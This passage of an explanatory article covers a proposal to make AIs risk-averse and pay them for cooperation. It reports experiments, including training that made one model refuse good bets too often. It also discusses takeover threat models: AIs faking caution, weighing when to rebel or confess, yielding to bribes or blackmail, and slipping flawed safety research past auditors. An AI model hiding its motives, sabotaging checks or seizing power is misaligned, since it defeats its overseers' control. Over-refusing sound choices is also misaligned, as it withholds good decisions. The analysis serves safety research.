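The figures in the last two columns are somewhat inflated, because the winners were chosen by their scores on the test itself. The 69% also excludes answers that the researchers' program couldn't read.

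The larger model in each family didn't consistently learn better, so these results don't show whether the method improves with capability. Model family mattered more than size, and the form of the questions also mattered. The best Qwen models made the cautious choice at least 90% of the time when the researchers varied the questions, but only 54% and 39% of the time on the standard ones.

Statements about character, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than instructions of the form "whenever this happens, do that". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Gemma models needed more than two million tokens of training before they changed much.

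As a control, the researchers also trained each model on a character who looks after a small-town mineral collection. The character's description doesn't mention risk or money, but training on it raised Gemma-4-12B's rate from 10% to 22%. The rate changed by at most about six percentage points on the other three models. A small part of Gemma-4-12B's improvement may therefore have nothing to do with risk aversion.

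### Caution in the wrong places

The training also changed choices it should have left alone. With the best description, Gemma-4-31B became worse at accepting good bets. Its accuracy on questions designed to detect too much caution fell from 82% to 62%.

The AI's caution with money carried over to computing time, where it chose the cautious option 81% of the time, up from 23%. It didn't carry over to gambles over saving lives, where the rate stayed at 15%. So an AI that is careful with money may not be careful with everything else it might want.

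Gemma-4-12B also became more cautious with money that belonged to a user. Its rate of cautious choices rose from 23% to 57%, even though the description included an instruction to follow the user's own attitude to risk. This is a problem for the comparison with hedge-fund traders, which assumes that an AI can be cautious with its own money while taking risks with its employer's.

General knowledge scores hardly changed. Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in expressed power-seeking, while survival instinct rose in some models and fell in others. The only large and consistent side effect was the shift towards immediate rewards.

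Ordinary safety training may already make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest systematically made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a fall of 2 to 8% in its appetite for risk. They see this partly as a drawback, since it can discourage valuable risks. The finding suggests that caution is compatible with ordinary good behaviour, and it comes from researchers who aren't involved in the proposal to pay AIs.

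### Bets with imaginary money

Most of these experiments asked a model to imagine that it had a bank account and to choose between hypothetical payments. Its answers are weak evidence of what it would do with real money, and weaker evidence of whether it would attempt a takeover. An AI with a real chance to seize power would have to notice the chance and estimate the odds itself, whereas the experiments listed the options and their probabilities. Even a cautious AI could rebel if it overestimated its chances.

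*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compared 20 models' choices about gambles when the models were told the odds and when they had to learn them from a record of past outcomes. Conversational models chose differently in the two cases. Developers who test such a model by stating the odds may therefore misjudge how it will act on odds it has learned from experience.

A bet's consequences can also affect how cautious a model is. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* reports an experiment in which bets affected either the number of processors available or how strongly researchers steered a model's behaviour. When the bets were only for tokens, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi had been less cautious when choosing for AIs, but with these consequences they became more cautious. The threat of steering made Opus more cautious than the loss of processors did. This is mildly encouraging, because people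 also tend to become more cautious when the stakes are real, but it isn't clear that the models believed the consequences were real.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest using real money in training. Developers might offer an AI a choice between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10, reward it for choosing as the formula requires, and then give it the winnings to spend. That would remove the doubt about small bets. But the stakes would still be far smaller than control of the world, and an AI with a hidden ambition could still fake caution.

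### A delay or a way out

One objection is that paying an AI only postpones a takeover until the AI is more likely to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept this for extremely powerful AIs, but they think weaker systems, or the same system earlier in its training, could do enough good work before then to help people align the stronger ones. Even a very capable system might doubt its chances for a while, since an apparent opportunity could be a test.

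Whether that works depends on what developers ask for. An AI that does ordinary coding for a wage loses little of its chance to rebel later, so it can take the money and wait. An AI that confesses to being misaligned gives up most of that chance. For a confession, the *p* in the formula is therefore the AI's chance of ever taking over, not its chance today. An AI that is 50% likely to succeed in taking over now but expects to be 97% likely to succeed in two years wouldn't confess for any sum if it were only 95% sure of payment. It would be more open to a deal if it expected developers to replace it before those two years were up.

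One critic of the proposal suggested that people might even be better off with early AIs that take risks. Such an AI might rebel while it was still very likely to fail, and a failed rebellion would alert the world far more effectively than a private deal. A defender of the proposal replied that the AI would rebel only if it had some real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, which is a large risk to accept. A failed attempt might also look like an ordinary malfunction. Developers could get similar evidence more safely by giving a cautious AI some money to donate to a particular charity and checking whether it bought paperclips instead.

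The critic still thought that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously. The critic also doubted that companies would keep using a model that had admitted it was misaligned. They might instead retrain models until none accepted the deal, which could select for systems that hide their motives better.

### Whether the AI would believe the promise

In the formula, the AI's confidence that it will be paid matters more than the amount offered. If the AI has a 50% chance of takeover, raising that confidence from 51% to 60% cuts the payment needed for cooperation from about $393 to $179. If the AI is only 49% confident, no payment is large enough.

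An AI has good reasons to be suspicious of offers from people. Developers control almost everything it sees, and both they and outside users will probably test it with fake offers. A promise to pay in ten years may look worthless if society is likely to change beyond recognition by then. People might also lose interest in keeping their word once they no longer need the AI's help.

Thornley and MacAskill would have companies start by paying AIs as promised, in training as well as in deployment, and never making false offers through certain reserved channels. A company could also publish an honesty policy or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. Governments could let AIs own property and sign contracts. Small payments make a company's offers more credible, because it can build a long record of paying 10 cents a day, and a capable AI will know that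 the company can easily afford it.

This argument seems more persuasive for wages than for a single large decision. A company's record of paying small sums on time for years is little evidence of how it would treat an AI that had just confessed to wanting control of the world.

### Bribes and threats

If developers can hire an AI for $394, a hostile government might be able to as well. *Risk-Averse AIs* responds that a cautious AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If the AI is 51% confident that its developers will pay $394 and no more than 50% confident that an outsider will keep its promise, it will turn down the outsider's offer, even if that offer is the whole universe.

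That protects developers only while the AI trusts them more than it trusts outsiders. By the same reasoning, it would side with any outsider who had a better reputation and a few hundred dollars to offer.

Threats are harder to deal with, because the utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound. Suppose an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and applies the formula with *α* = 0.01 to the number of blue minus the number of red. Unlimited blue paperclips are worth 1 to it, while 2,000 red ones are worth 1 − e^20, or about −485 million. It would give up a near-certainty of endless blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, so a blackmailer's threat to make them could work even if it was barely credible. An AI that cared only about its own bank balance would be less exposed, since it can't lose much more than it has.

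Thornley and MacAskill discuss this extreme fear of catastrophe mainly as a reason an AI might seize power or disobey instructions. They answer that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it, and could use its pay to soften one, for example by buying some blue paperclips. If it is 90% confident that it will have money to spend when disaster strikes, only a tenth of the danger remains, so it will tolerate an instruction that makes the disaster about ten times as likely. At 99.9% confidence, it will tolerate a factor of about 1,000.

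If the risk was tiny to begin with, a blackmailer could raise it by much more than that. The reply also assumes that a small payment can make up for much of the harm. They advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare, because the AI might then do terrible things to guard against even a tiny risk of something worse. They prefer to combine it with following instructions within fixed rules.

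### Work that nobody can check

Rewards work best when whoever gives them can tell good work from bad. Safety research is often hard to judge, and a misaligned AI could hand in a plan that looks sound but secretly helps it take over.

Developers could wait to pay until they are better able to assess the work. In the original example, this would raise the payment from $394 now to about $633 in five years. They could also audit a sample of the work in depth, or have a different model look for flaws. Even occasional audits should worry a cautious AI, because a takeover would give it little more than its pay would.

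Payment can make an AI prefer good work only if good work is more likely than bad work to get the AI what it wants. Suppose the AI is 90% confident of being paid for good research. Bad research would get past the auditors 60% of the time and, independently, give the AI a 50% chance of taking over. At least one of these would happen 80% of the time, so a large enough payment would make good work the better choice. If the auditors missed 80% of bad research, that figure would rise to 90%, the same as for good research, and no payment would be enough.

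One critic concluded that if an AI works only for a reward, people can get only work as good as they can measure. That is a serious limit for research meant to go beyond what they already understand. An AI that wanted to solve the problem would put effort into the parts that nobody could check, whereas an AI working only for its reward would have no reason to.
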